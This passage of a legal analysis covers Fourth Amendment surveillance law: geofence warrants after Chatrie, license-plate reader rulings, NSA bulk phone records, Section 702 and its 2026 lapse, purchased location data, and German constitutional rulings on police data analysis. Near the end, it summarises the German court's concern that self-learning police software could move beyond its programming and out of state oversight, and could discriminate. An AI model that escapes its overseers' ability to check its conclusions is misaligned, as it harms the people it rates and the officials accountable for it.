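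Kerr considered two ways Chatrie might have had Fourth Amendment rights. One was to treat Google's database as a set of private lockers. People who rent a storage locker keep their rights in what they put there, and Kerr agrees that the same is true of files they store online. He called this Chatrie's best argument, but thought Chatrie had too little control over the contents. Google created the records, and users could not store anything else with them. Google had said that users could "edit" their records, but Kerr took this to mean only that users could delete some of them. Gorsuch relied on much the same facts to conclude that the records belonged to Chatrie.

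The other way was equilibrium-adjustment. Kerr reads *Carpenter* as an adjustment that spares people from choosing between modern life and constant surveillance. Location History didn't force that choice, because people could leave it off and still use their phones. He also doubted that it had given the police much new power. Few reported prosecutions seem to involve geofence evidence, and Kerr suggested that the technique "may have been mostly a dud". Richard Salgado, who helped write Google's policy on these warrants, told him that they were little more than "investigative lottery tickets" and that police often gave up before asking for names.

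The evidence for this is thin, as Kerr acknowledged. It is mainly his impression and an email from Salgado, neither of which was in the trial record. Kagan cited Kerr's brief for the point that nobody is sure how often the technique works, but did not treat that as relevant to whether a search had occurred. A tool that seldom catches anyone hardly disturbs the balance that courts restore if that balance is about the power to catch criminals, but a failed geofence warrant still exposes people. The officers in Midlothian would have seen the trips to the school and the hospital even if the robber had left his phone at home.

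The Court agreed with Kerr that whether a search occurred should not depend on how much time the data covered. He had argued that any time limit would encourage officers to stop just short of it and start again, and Kagan rejected the government's proposed exemption for short periods partly for that reason. Kerr expected that a Court that set duration aside would ask whether the user had opted in and find no search. Kagan instead held that obtaining the data was a search regardless of duration.

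Kerr and the Court both tried to keep new technology from weakening old protections, but they disagreed about the result. They differed on how much power the database gave the police and on whether turning on a setting is a real choice. Equilibrium-adjustment doesn't settle either question.

### A search, but perhaps a lawful one

The Midlothian police had a warrant, so the government had never needed to defend a search without one. The Court's ruling therefore required warrants that officers using this technique were already getting. A ruling for the government would have let them stop. But the Court did not decide whether a geofence warrant can be valid, and sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit.

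Kerr had suggested that the justices concentrate on the warrant because he thought they might agree on it more easily. He argued that a geofence warrant is lawful if it is narrow enough in time and area. Chatrie argued that no such warrant can be lawful, because Google has to look through the records of every user to find the few inside the area. He compared this to opening every safe-deposit box in a bank because one of them may contain stolen goods. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, adopted similar reasoning and held that geofence warrants are modern general warrants.

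The dispute is over whether a computer searches a record when it checks the record and moves on. Kerr says it does not. He compares the check to trying a key in a lock it does not fit, which reveals nothing about what is behind the door. Likewise, nobody at Google or in the police sees the records of phones outside the circle. This answers the safe-deposit comparison well, since a person who opens a box sees what is in it. It is a weaker answer to the older objection to general warrants, that they let officers look into the affairs of people they have no reason to suspect. Eighteen of the nineteen phones on the Midlothian list belonged to people other than Chatrie, and the police had no particular reason to suspect any one of them when they asked for the list.

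The two-hour tracks are harder to defend. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, wrote that this part of the warrant and the release of names violated the Fourth Amendment because the officers, not the magistrate, decided whose movements and identities to uncover. The warrant said only that they would "attempt to narrow down the list". Kerr was unsure whether the wider tracking was lawful, and he found it odd that magistrates across the country were writing into court orders a policy Google had designed to protect its users.

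Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, an analysis published the week of the ruling, points out that Chatrie's argument would also rule out other searches that begin without a suspect, such as tower dumps and orders for the names of everyone who searched for a certain phrase online. In August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi cited *Chatrie* in ruling that tower dumps are unconstitutional general warrants.

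Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing. He has to show that the warrant was invalid and then overcome the good-faith exception, which applies unless, for instance, the officers misled the magistrate or the warrant was so plainly defective that no reasonable officer would have trusted it. The Supreme Court had given no guidance on such warrants in 2019, so the officers had little reason to think theirs was bad. According to the North Carolina commentary, the courts will "almost certainly" apply the exception. A majority of the Fourth Circuit's judges said in 2025 that it applied. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026), a legal trade report, reported in October 2026 that the court had scheduled a new hearing after further briefing.

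| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Google receives its first geofence warrant |
| 2018 | Google receives 982 |
| June 2019 | Police in Midlothian obtain theirs |
| 2020 | Google receives more than 11,000 |
| 2022 | The trial judge finds the warrant unlawful but admits the evidence |
| 2024 | A Fourth Circuit panel finds no search; the Fifth Circuit bans geofence warrants |
| July 2025 | Google moves Location History onto users' own phones |
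| June 2026 | The Supreme Court finds a search and leaves the warrant to the Fourth Circuit |

The Supreme Court first ruled on geofence warrants ten years after the first known one, compared with thirty-three years for wiretaps. The correction also took ten years, if a ruling that leaves the warrants' validity undecided counts as one. By July 2025, eleven months before the ruling, Google was storing location data only on users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. That engineering decision did more to stop these searches than any judge outside the Fifth Circuit. Google could reverse it, but only the Court or a constitutional amendment can undo the Court's holding.

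The ruling will matter for other companies because many apps still collect location data on their own servers. The North Carolina commentary gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect a customer's precise location and sets no specific limit on how long it keeps the data. Police will now normally need a warrant to get such records.

### Cameras that read license plates

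Automatic license plate readers photograph passing cars and store the plate number, time and place, often with details such as make and model. Police can search these records to find where a particular car has been, or which cars passed through an area at a given time, which is close to what a geofence warrant does with phones. Flock Safety, a private company, runs a widely used network that lets an officer in one state search sightings from many others. Officers ordinarily search it without a warrant.

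Until October 2026 judges had consistently allowed this, usually relying on *Knotts*, the 1983 beeper ruling about movements on public roads. Some were uneasy. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a 2025 case about a string of robberies, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult" but ruled for the government because plate readers differed too much from the phone records in *Carpenter*. *N.D.Ohio*, a digest of the decision on a Fourth Amendment blog, summarized the judge's position as leaving room for a different result someday.

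*Chatrie* gave defendants a new argument. In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, began following a car driven by Melisa Kyle and looked up its plate on Flock. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. According to Judge Sara Hill's opinion, quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason, all he knew then was that the car had a California plate. Flock returned more than fifty sightings across several states over a month. Alaniz stopped Kyle for changing lanes without signalling, questioned her about her travels, then searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

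On 1 October 2026 Hill ruled that looking up the month of records without a warrant was an unconstitutional search, and she excluded the drugs. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, reported that Hill cited *Chatrie* repeatedly. Hill answered the argument from *Knotts* by pointing out that phones also move through public places where anyone can see their owners. She accepted that the cameras reveal less than a phone does, but objected that they record every car and let police consult the results later for any purpose. She wrote that people expect a friend to mention having seen them near a shop, but don't expect a stranger to produce a log of their last thirty days. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told Smalley that no court had previously required a warrant for plate-reader searches.

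Kyle, unlike Carpenter and, so far, Chatrie, kept the evidence out of court. The ruling in her case also came quickly, less than five months after the stop. But a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, and eight weeks later, in late November, Judge Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to suppress plate-reader evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reported that Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. He held that the database gives only a "snapshot" of a car at one moment on a public road. He also declined to consider what Flock might be able to do in future, which Hill had imagined as "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city".

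Lewis is right that today's plate-reader network is a much weaker tracker than a phone. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, while Location History takes about 720 readings a day, and no plate reader follows a driver indoors. Kagan had stressed that Google's data was precise and reached into private homes, and she distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper in that case had been on public roads. A judge can therefore apply *Chatrie* faithfully and still rule for the police in a plate-reader case.

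His refusal to look ahead is harder to reconcile with the Supreme Court's practice. In both *Kyllo* and *Carpenter*, the justices wrote their rules to account for more advanced technology. A judge who waits until there are enough cameras to track a car everywhere will rule only after the police have been tracking cars that way for some time.

Hill's ruling also has a weakness. She objected to tracking "over an extended period of time", which again raises the question of how long is too long. Kagan avoided that question for phones by protecting even two hours. Nobody has proposed protecting a single photograph of a car on a highway, so a court that limits plate readers will probably have to draw a line somewhere between one sighting and fifty. The argument about voluntary choice in Kerr's brief does not help the police here, because drivers do not opt in to displaying a plate, but his rejection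 of any line based on duration would make Hill's rule difficult to defend.

### Challenges to the whole network

A motion to suppress tests one search of one car, and the people with the strongest complaint about a plate-reader network may never become defendants who could file one. In May 2025, according to Sanders, Texas authorities searched 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman they said had given herself an abortion, including cameras in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared she was bleeding to death and that his office wanted to get her to a hospital. No judge had to approve the search. Some officers have also used Flock to stalk people.

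Opponents of license-plate cameras have sued cities directly, and so far they have lost. In Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, argued that the city's cameras violate the Fourth Amendment. The judge ruled that cameras at fixed points do not capture all of a person's movements. In October 2026 a California trial court dismissed *SIREN v. San Jose*, in which two non-profit groups challenged warrantless searches of data from the city's nearly five hundred cameras. In *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, Nishar and Crocker (2026), writing for one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, said the plaintiffs would appeal. They argue that the court ignored Supreme Court rulings on how much location data reveals when police can collect it over time.

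| Case | Date | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sturdivant* (Ohio) | June 2025 | Criminal | No warrant needed |
| Ruling by Judge Virginia Phillips (California) | September 2026 | Federal | Querying Flock is not a search |
| Kyle (Oklahoma) | October 2026 | Criminal | Warrant needed for a month of records; evidence excluded |
| *SIREN v. San Jose* (California) | October 2026 | Civil | Dismissed; plaintiffs plan to appeal |
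| Ruling by Judge Bill Lewis (Alabama) | November 2026 | Criminal | No warrant needed; evidence admitted |

Flock expects a higher court to overturn Hill's decision and says that most rulings, including several recent ones in Oklahoma, favour its position. Flock is right about the count, but most of those judges ruled before *Chatrie*, when the government could still argue that short periods of location data fell outside the Fourth Amendment. The Norfolk plaintiffs have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which also has to decide what to do about Chatrie's warrant.

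## Secret bulk collection and purchased data

Drivers can see the cameras that photograph their plates, but people usually don't learn that an agency has secretly collected their records or bought them from a company, so they have no basis for a court challenge. The US government has used both methods to obtain data about millions of people it did not suspect of anything, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on either.

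### The NSA's phone records

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect records of phone calls made inside the United States. The records listed the two phone numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. Phone companies supplied them without a court order.

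In May 2006 the government took the program to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that Congress created in 1978 to approve foreign intelligence wiretaps. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI ask the court for records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. It argued that every call record was relevant because analysts could not trace a suspect's unknown contacts without a complete set. The judges heard from no opposing lawyer. By the end of 2013 fifteen judges had approved the program a total of thirty-five times, but none had written an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed it until August of that year.

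The court let analysts look up a number only on reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism, but they could then see its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each phone had 75 contacts, one search could reach about 420,000 numbers. In 2009 the Justice Department admitted that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which only about 2,000 met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton, who could act only because the government had reported itself, wrote that the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively", and for several months he made the NSA ask permission for each search.

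Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, ended the secrecy in June 2013 by giving reporters an order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was one of those customers and sued within a week. That December, two trial judges disagreed about *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 ruling on dialled numbers. Richard Leon in Washington thought a ruling about brief monitoring of one robbery suspect could not justify collecting years of records about everyone. William Pauley in New York thought *Smith* was still binding.

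The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled for the ACLU on 7 May 2015 without deciding whether the program was constitutional. It held that Congress had never authorised the program, since "relevant to an investigation" cannot mean every call record in the country. The government argued that Congress had approved the secret court's reading by renewing Section 215 after the court adopted it. The judges answered that Congress could not have approved a program that many of its members, and the public, did not know about.

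They left the program running because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was already debating it. The USA FREEDOM Act, signed on 2 June, banned bulk collection after a six-month transition. The government asked the secret court to let collection resume in the meantime, and Judge Michael Mosman agreed, writing that the Second Circuit's reading did not bind him. Collection stopped at the end of November 2015, fourteen years after it began.

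Under the new system, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the secret court's approval to request the records of a suspected number and its contacts. The agency still received 534 million records from 40 targets in 2017. In 2018 it deleted everything it had gathered this way, because companies had sent it records it had no right to hold. It stopped using the system the next year, and the legal authority expired in March 2020.

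### Moalin

In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the original program had made a concrete difference to an investigation. The program had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver named Basaaly Moalin.

The FBI had investigated Moalin in 2003 and closed the case. In 2007 the NSA reported that a San Diego phone number had been in indirect contact with extremists in Somalia, and the FBI began listening to Moalin's calls under a secret court order. In February 2013 a jury convicted him and three other men over $10,900 sent to support al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. Four months later, after Snowden's leak, an FBI official defending the program before Congress described its part in the case, which the defence had not known about.

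In *United States v. Moalin* (2020) the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that the collection had broken the law. Judge Marsha Berzon also saw considerable force in the argument that it violated the Fourth Amendment, because a database of millions of other people's calls let analysts infer much more from Moalin's own records than the police had learned about Smith, but she did not decide the point. After reading the classified file, which the defence could not see, the court concluded that the phone records had not tainted the trial evidence, and it upheld the convictions. Berzon wrote that any different impression officials had given the public was inconsistent with the file. The program had therefore contributed less to its one claimed success than Congress had been told.

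The court also held that prosecutors must tell defendants when they use evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance.

### Standing and state secrets

Moalin could object because prosecutors had charged him. People who have not been charged must show standing, a concrete injury of their own, to challenge a secret program. That is hard when they cannot find out whether the government has watched them.

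The leading case, *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), concerned Section 702 of FISA, the 1978 law on foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress added the section in 2008, after *The New York Times* exposed another of Bush's programs, which intercepted Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Section 702 lets agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that the secret court approves the procedures for choosing targets and for storing and searching the communications collected, but not the individual targets. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who regularly spoke to people abroad sued on the day Section 702 took effect.

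The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. Justice Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Before the plaintiffs were harmed, he reasoned, the government would have to target one of their contacts, choose Section 702 over its other powers, win the secret court's approval, succeed in the interception, and catch a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. Some plaintiffs had begun flying abroad to talk in person, but Alito held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come. Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought it very likely that agencies with the motive and the means to listen to such conversations would do so.

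Alito denied that this put Section 702 beyond review, since prosecutors who used such evidence would have to notify the defendant, who could then object. The government's lawyer had given the Court the same assurance. But until October 2013, the Justice Department did not notify defendants when Section 702 had led it to other evidence. The majority had therefore rejected the civil suit partly because it expected challenges from criminal defendants, some of whom were not being told that they had grounds to object.

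A plaintiff who has some proof may still lose because of the state-secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), when the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force crash asked for the accident report. The justices accepted the claim of secrecy without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment on board.

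The state secrets privilege protected the phone-records program from a lawsuit years before Snowden. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA was collecting Americans' call records, and customers including the writer Studs Terkel sued AT&T in Chicago. The government asserted the privilege, and the judge dismissed the case because the customers could not show standing without evidence that AT&T had handed over their records. Snowden's document later gave the ACLU evidence of this kind.

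The state secrets privilege has also defeated plaintiffs who had better evidence. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit thought the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had enough evidence for a trial on whether the NSA was copying its internet traffic, but ended the suit because the government could not defend itself without revealing how the system worked. In 2022, in *FBI v. Fazaga*, the Supreme Court held unanimously that FISA's procedure for judges to review surveillance material in private had not displaced the privilege.

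In *Clapper*, Alito gave a serious reason for secrecy, but it applies to surveillance of chosen targets, not to bulk collection. If courts had to establish whether the government was listening to a plaintiff, a terrorist could find out by filing a lawsuit. Even if a judge reviewed the evidence privately, the terrorist could infer the answer from whether the case continued. But telling a Verizon customer that the NSA holds every Verizon customer's records doesn't reveal whom the agency suspects.

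### Hasbajrami and the search of stored emails

Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, was able to challenge Section 702 in court because the government eventually told him it had used the law in his case. Agents arrested him in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and was serving a fifteen-year sentence when the government revealed that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. A judge let him withdraw the plea but refused to suppress the evidence. He pleaded guilty again and appealed.

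Agencies may not target Americans or permanent residents under Section 702, but they keep what such people write to a foreign target. FBI agents can then search the stored messages by a person's name or email address without a warrant. According to the ACLU (2026), they ran dozens of these searches on Hasbajrami in 2011. In his case, the Second Circuit ruled in 2019 that the original collection was lawful but that each search of the database had to be reasonable separately. It relied on *Riley*, which required police to get a warrant before searching a phone they lawfully held. The court also said that the size of the database and domestic investigators' access to it made such searches look "more like a general warrant".

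In January 2025 the trial court held in *U.S. v. Hasbajrami* (2025) that these searches presumptively need a warrant. The government invoked an exception for foreign intelligence, which applies when getting a warrant would hinder time-sensitive work. The judge found that the searches had lasted many months and that agents could easily have sought a warrant. She still admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, because in 2011 the agents had followed procedures that the secret court had approved. The Second Circuit heard a second appeal on 28 April 2026, more than fourteen years after the arrest.

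No court had reached this conclusion before. CSIS's *Section 702*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, gives the usual answer, that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. The comparison is weak because people send their tax returns to the government, whereas Hasbajrami wrote to somebody else. The intelligence agencies raise a better, practical objection. They say they often run such a search as the first step in assessing a threat, before they could have probable cause. But the agents in *Kyllo* had the same difficulty with their thermal imager, and the Supreme Court still required a warrant.

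The secret court held in 2024 that these searches need no warrant. The Congressional Research Service expects that if the Second Circuit upholds the trial court, agents could keep searching under the secret court's rule, while federal trial judges in three states could exclude what the agents found.

### The 2026 renewal fight

Congress could end this disagreement by requiring a warrant when it renews Section 702, which was due to expire on 20 April 2026. CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* reported that the Trump administration wanted eighteen more months without reforms, but members of both parties resisted and Congress extended the law by only ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. According to ABC News (2026), the bill would increase the criminal penalties for abuse and require the FBI to give written statements for searches involving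 Americans. It did not require a warrant, and the Senate declined to take it up, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Both chambers then extended the law by another 45 days.

Democratic support collapsed in the meantime. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes this to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to briefly lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The law lapsed on 12 June, the first time Congress had let that happen. The *Texas Law Review* note had described a lapse as unlikely.

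Collection continued because the secret court had approved another year of it on 17 March. Such an order stays in force for its full term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), so companies must keep supplying data until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, agencies will generally need a separate order for each target under the stricter 1978 rules.

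The public cannot read the order that keeps the program going. Ron Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator, told colleagues in June that it describes serious abuses affecting Americans' rights. Press reports summarised by the Brennan Center, a law institute that favours a warrant rule, say that the FBI, the NSA and the CIA have used filtering tools to search for Americans' messages without following the rules Congress wrote in 2024. The government published the previous year's opinion within six months but missed the legal deadline for this one, as Baratta (2026) reported in September in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. The privacy group EPIC has sued to obtain the opinion.

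If the press reports are right, the official counts of searches are too low. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) says the FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center testified in January that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number could be much higher. If a filtering tool kept searches out of the count, the program would look reformed to the legislators deciding whether to renew it.

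In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore Section 702. The government estimates that Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily briefing (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Supporters in both parties hoped to restore it through the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress takes over (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether to include it in the bill.

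### Buying data instead of demanding it

Many phone apps collect their users' locations and pass them on to data brokers, which resell them. An agency that buys this data does not need approval from any judge, including one on a secret court. Lawyers call such data commercially available information.

Agencies hold that *Carpenter* covers only orders that compel a company to produce records, as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in a 2021 memo to Congress. The position has support in older law because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, and police may generally use what a private person chooses to give them. A broker that also sells its data to advertisers is plainly selling by choice.

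The weakness in the government's defense of buying data is that it relies on the company's choice to sell. *Carpenter* rested partly on the point that phone owners never meaningfully choose to share their movements, and a company's willingness to sell does not change that. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) makes this argument and adds that no court has ruled on whether agencies may buy data they could not compel companies to hand over. *Chatrie* strengthens the case against such purchases by extending protection to a location feature that users switch on themselves. But the police in that case had obtained an order against Google, so the government can argue that *Chatrie*, like *Carpenter*, applies only to compelled disclosure.

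Courts may wait a long time for a good test case, because agents who buy data to find a lead can then gather evidence by ordinary means, and the defendant may never learn of the purchase.

What the public knows about the scale comes mainly from reporters and from letters to members of Congress:

- In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought location data harvested from consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.
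- The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it received phone location data that included devices in the United States. It said that staff had received permission to search the American data five times in two and a half years.
- Several military branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day, according to Just Security.
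- In a letter released in January 2024 the NSA confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet connections.
- FBI director Kash Patel confirmed in March 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' data and would not rule out location data, the Foundation for American Innovation reported.

The Associated Press reported in 2022 that local police were also buying access to app location data, through a search tool that a Virginia company, Fog Data Science, sold for as little as $7,500 a year. An officer could use the tool to find the phones near a crime scene, much as with a geofence warrant, but without a judge's approval.

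A panel advising the director of national intelligence wrote, in a report declassified in 2023, that the data agencies can buy covers nearly everyone and is of a kind they could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person, if at all. A court trying to establish what limits existed before such data was for sale would find it hard to get a clearer statement.

The government's main practical argument is that everyone else can buy the same data. In April 2024 President Biden's White House opposed a ban on these purchases because foreign adversaries and private companies could still obtain and use the data. This is a good reason for a military agency to check what a hostile service could learn about American soldiers, but a weaker one for letting domestic investigators skip a warrant, since a foreign intelligence service cannot arrest people in the United States. It is also an argument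 for barring brokers from selling the data to anyone.

Officials also point to internal controls. A 2024 policy framework calls for extra protection for "sensitive" purchased data, but location tracking is not on any list of what counts as sensitive. The agency that wants a dataset also decides whether it holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information and which safeguards it needs.

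### Two bills

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain sensitive records, including location data, that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The bill was narrow and did not change Section 702. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, with support and opposition in both parties, but the Senate never took it up.

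The Government Surveillance Reform Act is broader. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the current version in March 2026, among them Wyden and the Republican senator Mike Lee. As the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, describes it, the act would:

- require a warrant to read Americans' communications in the Section 702 database, except in emergencies, with the person's consent, or where a court order already covers the person;
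- stop federal agencies from buying Americans' information from data brokers without a warrant;
- require a warrant for location data however the government gets it, and for compelled disclosure of web browsing, search and chatbot records;
- repeal a 2024 change that widened the range of businesses the government can compel to help with Section 702 surveillance.

That last provision is a response to a warning from a lawyer the secret court appointed to advise it. The 2024 wording covers anyone with access to equipment that carries communications, and the lawyer thought this could include landlords and almost any business with a Wi-Fi network.

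The act would still let a company voluntarily give the government non-location data without a warrant. An agency that could no longer pay for browsing records could therefore ask companies to provide them for free. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

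## Surveillance laws before German and European courts

An American who suspects that an agency holds their phone records usually cannot sue without evidence, but a German can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to strike down a law that lets an agency collect such records. Complainants ordinarily have to go through the lower courts first. Secret surveillance is an exception, because people who never learn of it could not challenge it there. In *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (Kurz and Eickstädt, 2026), Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer who brings such cases, says complainants need only show a heightened likelihood that the surveillance will affect them. They don't have to be facing charges, and the police need not have used the law yet.

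The court received 4,722 constitutional complaints in 2025 and accepts only a small share for decision, so organisations pick the legal question and find suitable complainants. Görlitz works for one of them, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a Berlin non-profit founded in 2015 that currently has 26 cases about state surveillance.

In Germany, almost any use of personal data by the state interferes with a right, so courts argue about whether the interference is proportionate, while American courts argue about whether the police did something that counts as a search. German judges ask whether the law has a legitimate aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the burden on people is excessive for what the state gains.

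### The census and the computer

The German government planned a census for 27 April 1983 under a law that let officials use the answers to correct local population registers and pass data to other authorities. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census two weeks before it was due, and on 15 December it struck down those provisions. It held that people may in principle decide for themselves who receives their personal data and for what purpose. It based this right, known as informational self-determination, on the constitution's protection of human dignity and personal development. The judges reasoned that people who cannot tell what the state knows about them may stop doing things that attract attention, such as joining a demonstration, and that no piece of personal data is trivial once computers can link records. Seven years earlier, in *Miller*, the US Supreme Court had held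 that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment interest in their banks' records about them.

As a result of the census judgment, an authority that collects data for one purpose needs a new legal basis to use it for another. The legislature rewrote the census law, and the census took place in 1987.

In December 2006 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia let its domestic intelligence agency secretly break into computers over the internet. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court voided the provision on 27 February 2008. It held that existing rights left a gap, because someone who gets into a person's computer can see a large part of that person's life. To fill the gap, it created a new right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems. The state may override this right only with a judge's order and factual signs of a concrete danger to something as important as a human life. In *Riley*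 (2014), the US Supreme Court made a similar observation about how much of a person's life a phone can contain.

Before the end of 2008, Parliament gave the federal police the power to search computers secretly, and the court found parts of that law unconstitutional in 2016. A 2017 law extended such searches to ordinary criminal investigations. The court ruled on that law eight years later, in June 2025, and held that a covert search that also captures live communications must satisfy both the 2008 right and the older secrecy of telecommunications (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2025).

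### The 2023 judgment on police data analysis

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis program from the American company Palantir, and ran it as hessenDATA to connect previously separate police databases. The state legislature gave the practice a legal basis in 2018. Hamburg adopted a nearly identical law in 2019 but never used it. GFF and other groups filed complaints against the Hessian law in 2019 and, according to GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*, against Hamburg's in November 2020.

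At a hearing in December 2022, the court learned how Hesse used the program. About 2,100 people had access, and they used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of these, the aim was to prevent future crimes, without any specific danger in view. The case files in the system covered witnesses, people who had reported crimes and people involved in traffic accidents. When the judges asked about bystanders, the Hessian interior ministry said that nobody in the data was "uninvolved" in the police sense, since the police had a record of them.

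On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court held both laws unconstitutional as far as they allowed this preventive analysis. The English text of the judgment, *Automated data analysis* (2023), explains that linking old records can produce new knowledge, such as a profile of where a person goes and whom they know. Analysis therefore needs its own justification, even if the police collected every record lawfully. The appeals court in *Jones* had reasoned similarly in 2010 about a month of car journeys.

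The required justification varies by degree, and the legislature can choose how strong it must be by limiting the data and the methods.

| Severity | What the law lets police do | What the law must require |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Analyse large amounts of mixed data with open searches, profiling or complex software | An identifiable danger to something especially weighty, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
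| Less serious | Analyse limited data with limited methods | An identifiable danger to something of considerable weight, or protection of something especially weighty without such a danger |
| No separate intrusion | Learn only what officers could realistically find by hand, more slowly | The ordinary limits on reusing data |

An "identifiable danger" exists when specific facts point to a certain kind of incident in the foreseeable future and to people whom the police can at least roughly identify. General experience of crime is not enough.

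The bottom of the scale is a baseline in Kerr's sense. The judges noted that the older rules on reusing data came from a time when people linked the data themselves, so the hours in a working day limited what the police could learn. Alito's opinion in *Jones* rested on a similar limit. The German court uses the baseline differently, letting a legislature go far beyond what officers could do by hand, provided the reasons for doing so get stronger as well.

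Hesse's and Hamburg's laws were in the top row because they set almost no limits on data or methods. In its summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court warned that the police could build profiles of individuals and whole circles of people "with just one click". Hesse's police said they worked more cautiously, starting from a serious crime that somebody had committed or probably committed. The court replied that this still did not require an identifiable danger.

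### What the judges wrote about self-learning systems

Hamburg's legislators had changed the word "analysis" to "interpretation" to signal that officers would not use self-learning software, but the court found that the new word did not exclude anything. Defenders of the laws also argued that unlimited analysis was not yet technically possible. The judges answered that a law's severity depends on what it permits, including things that become possible only later. According to bidt, a Bavarian research institute on digital change, Hesse was using only an ordinary algorithm, but Germany's top court set its standards as if the police were using artificial intelligence, and so addressed that technology for the first time.

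The judges saw a special risk in self-learning systems for several reasons. Such a system can refine police profiles or create new ones, and then rate how dangerous a person is. As it learns, it can move so far from its original programming that nobody can check its conclusions, and the state may lose oversight of it. It may also discriminate, and if a private or foreign company supplies the software, outsiders might manipulate the data or read it unnoticed. The court therefore allowed self-learning systems in police work only with special procedural safeguards. A law that lets police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger must explicitly exclude such systems.

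Reviewing a statute has a large advantage over ruling on a motion to suppress, because the judge has to consider what the technology might do in future. An open-ended statute already authorises the next version of the software. Judge Lewis in Alabama would not consider what licence-plate cameras might later do, and a judge with one search to rule on has some reason to refuse. Kerr's advice that courts should wait until a technology settles also has less force here, because the German court forbade no product and a legislature can change where its law sits on the scale as it learns more.

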